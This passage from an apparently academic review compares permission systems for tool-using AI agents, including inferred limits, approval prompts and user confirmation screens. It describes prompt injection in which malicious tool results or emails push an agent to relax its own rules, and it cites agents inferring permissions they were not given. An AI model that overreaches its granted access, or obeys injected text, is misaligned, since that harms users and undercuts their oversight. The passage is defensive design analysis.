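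Wu and colleagues argue that agents need automatic permission decisions because they use more data than people can reasonably evaluate. Shi and colleagues write that approving every tool call takes too much effort and removes the benefit of using an agent. The high approval rates for Claude Code's prompts support both arguments.

Critics object that users can't see how a model reached its decision. Michael and Roesner found this problem in commercial agents, including the chatbot that inferred permission to create an email draft. Zhu and colleagues add that telling a model to follow least privilege does not guarantee that it will. The model can also fail without an attacker. Yan cites the AmPermBench test, in which automatic systems failed to catch some actions that went too far when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

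Attackers can also target the inference. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious text in a tool's results could lead Progent to relax its own rules. Progent requires approval, so this can't happen silently, but the risk remains if the user approves carelessly or sets the system to accept every expansion.

This danger depends on what the model has read. A model given only the user's typed request can misinterpret it, but can't be manipulated by a web page. A model that infers permissions while it works, as in AC4A's YOLO mode, can be manipulated by a page it reads as well as misinterpret the request. Inferring permissions is therefore much easier to justify for "book the Tuesday flight" than for "do what this email asks".

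Users are also more likely to notice limits that are too narrow, because the agent stops, than limits that are too broad, which cause no visible problem until the agent misuses the extra access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring wrongly blocked actions and the burden on users as well as attacks. None of the four systems has been tested on all three with real users. According to Salerno and colleagues, a review of 59 papers and 21 products concluded that agent security is mainly a problem of how agents and people interact, so such tests would need to examine that interaction.

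### Showing the limits to the user

A compromise is to infer the limits and show them to the user before the agent starts. Conseca's design lets developers ask users to approve each policy, and AC4A's Infer mode waits for confirmation. For the flight, the screen might show one flight on Tuesday 8 December, the card labelled "work" and a maximum price of $400. The user could correct the date or lower the maximum price.

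This works best when the screen names things the user recognises. Few people could judge a list of OAuth scopes or the text patterns Conseca uses for its rules. Plain language helps only if it matches the rule the system enforces. In Conseca, the model writes both the rule and the reason for it, and Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to check that the two match. Without that check, a user could approve a sensible sentence attached to a much broader rule. Generating the description from the rule with ordinary code would be safer, just as a mail program should build its final screen from the actual message.

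The confirmation becomes another permission prompt when the user can only accept or refuse what the model has decided, especially if it appears for every task. In MiniScope's simulation of three months of Gmail use, the lowest prompt rate was still nearly one request in five. Progent reduced successful attacks to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion of it, but Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer would always reject a malicious address. That assumption seems optimistic, because Yan's participants approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw after writing their own rules.

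People may check a summary of a task more carefully than a single command, since Claude Code users reject far more plans than individual actions. But nobody appears to have tested whether people notice a wrong limit in such a summary. An experiment could test this by changing the card or widening the dates in some summaries and counting how many users correct them.

The system can avoid many confirmations by asking only about what the request leaves open. If the user has one work card and four flights leave on Tuesday, the system should use the card without asking and let the user choose a flight, instead of choosing one itself and asking for approval.

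Alice's email could work the same way. The system could show her list and let the user select the tasks for the agent to do, with the access each one needs. An instruction hidden in another message would not be on the list. If an attacker had taken over Alice's account and added a harmful task, it would appear among the others, and the user would have to recognise it and leave it unselected.
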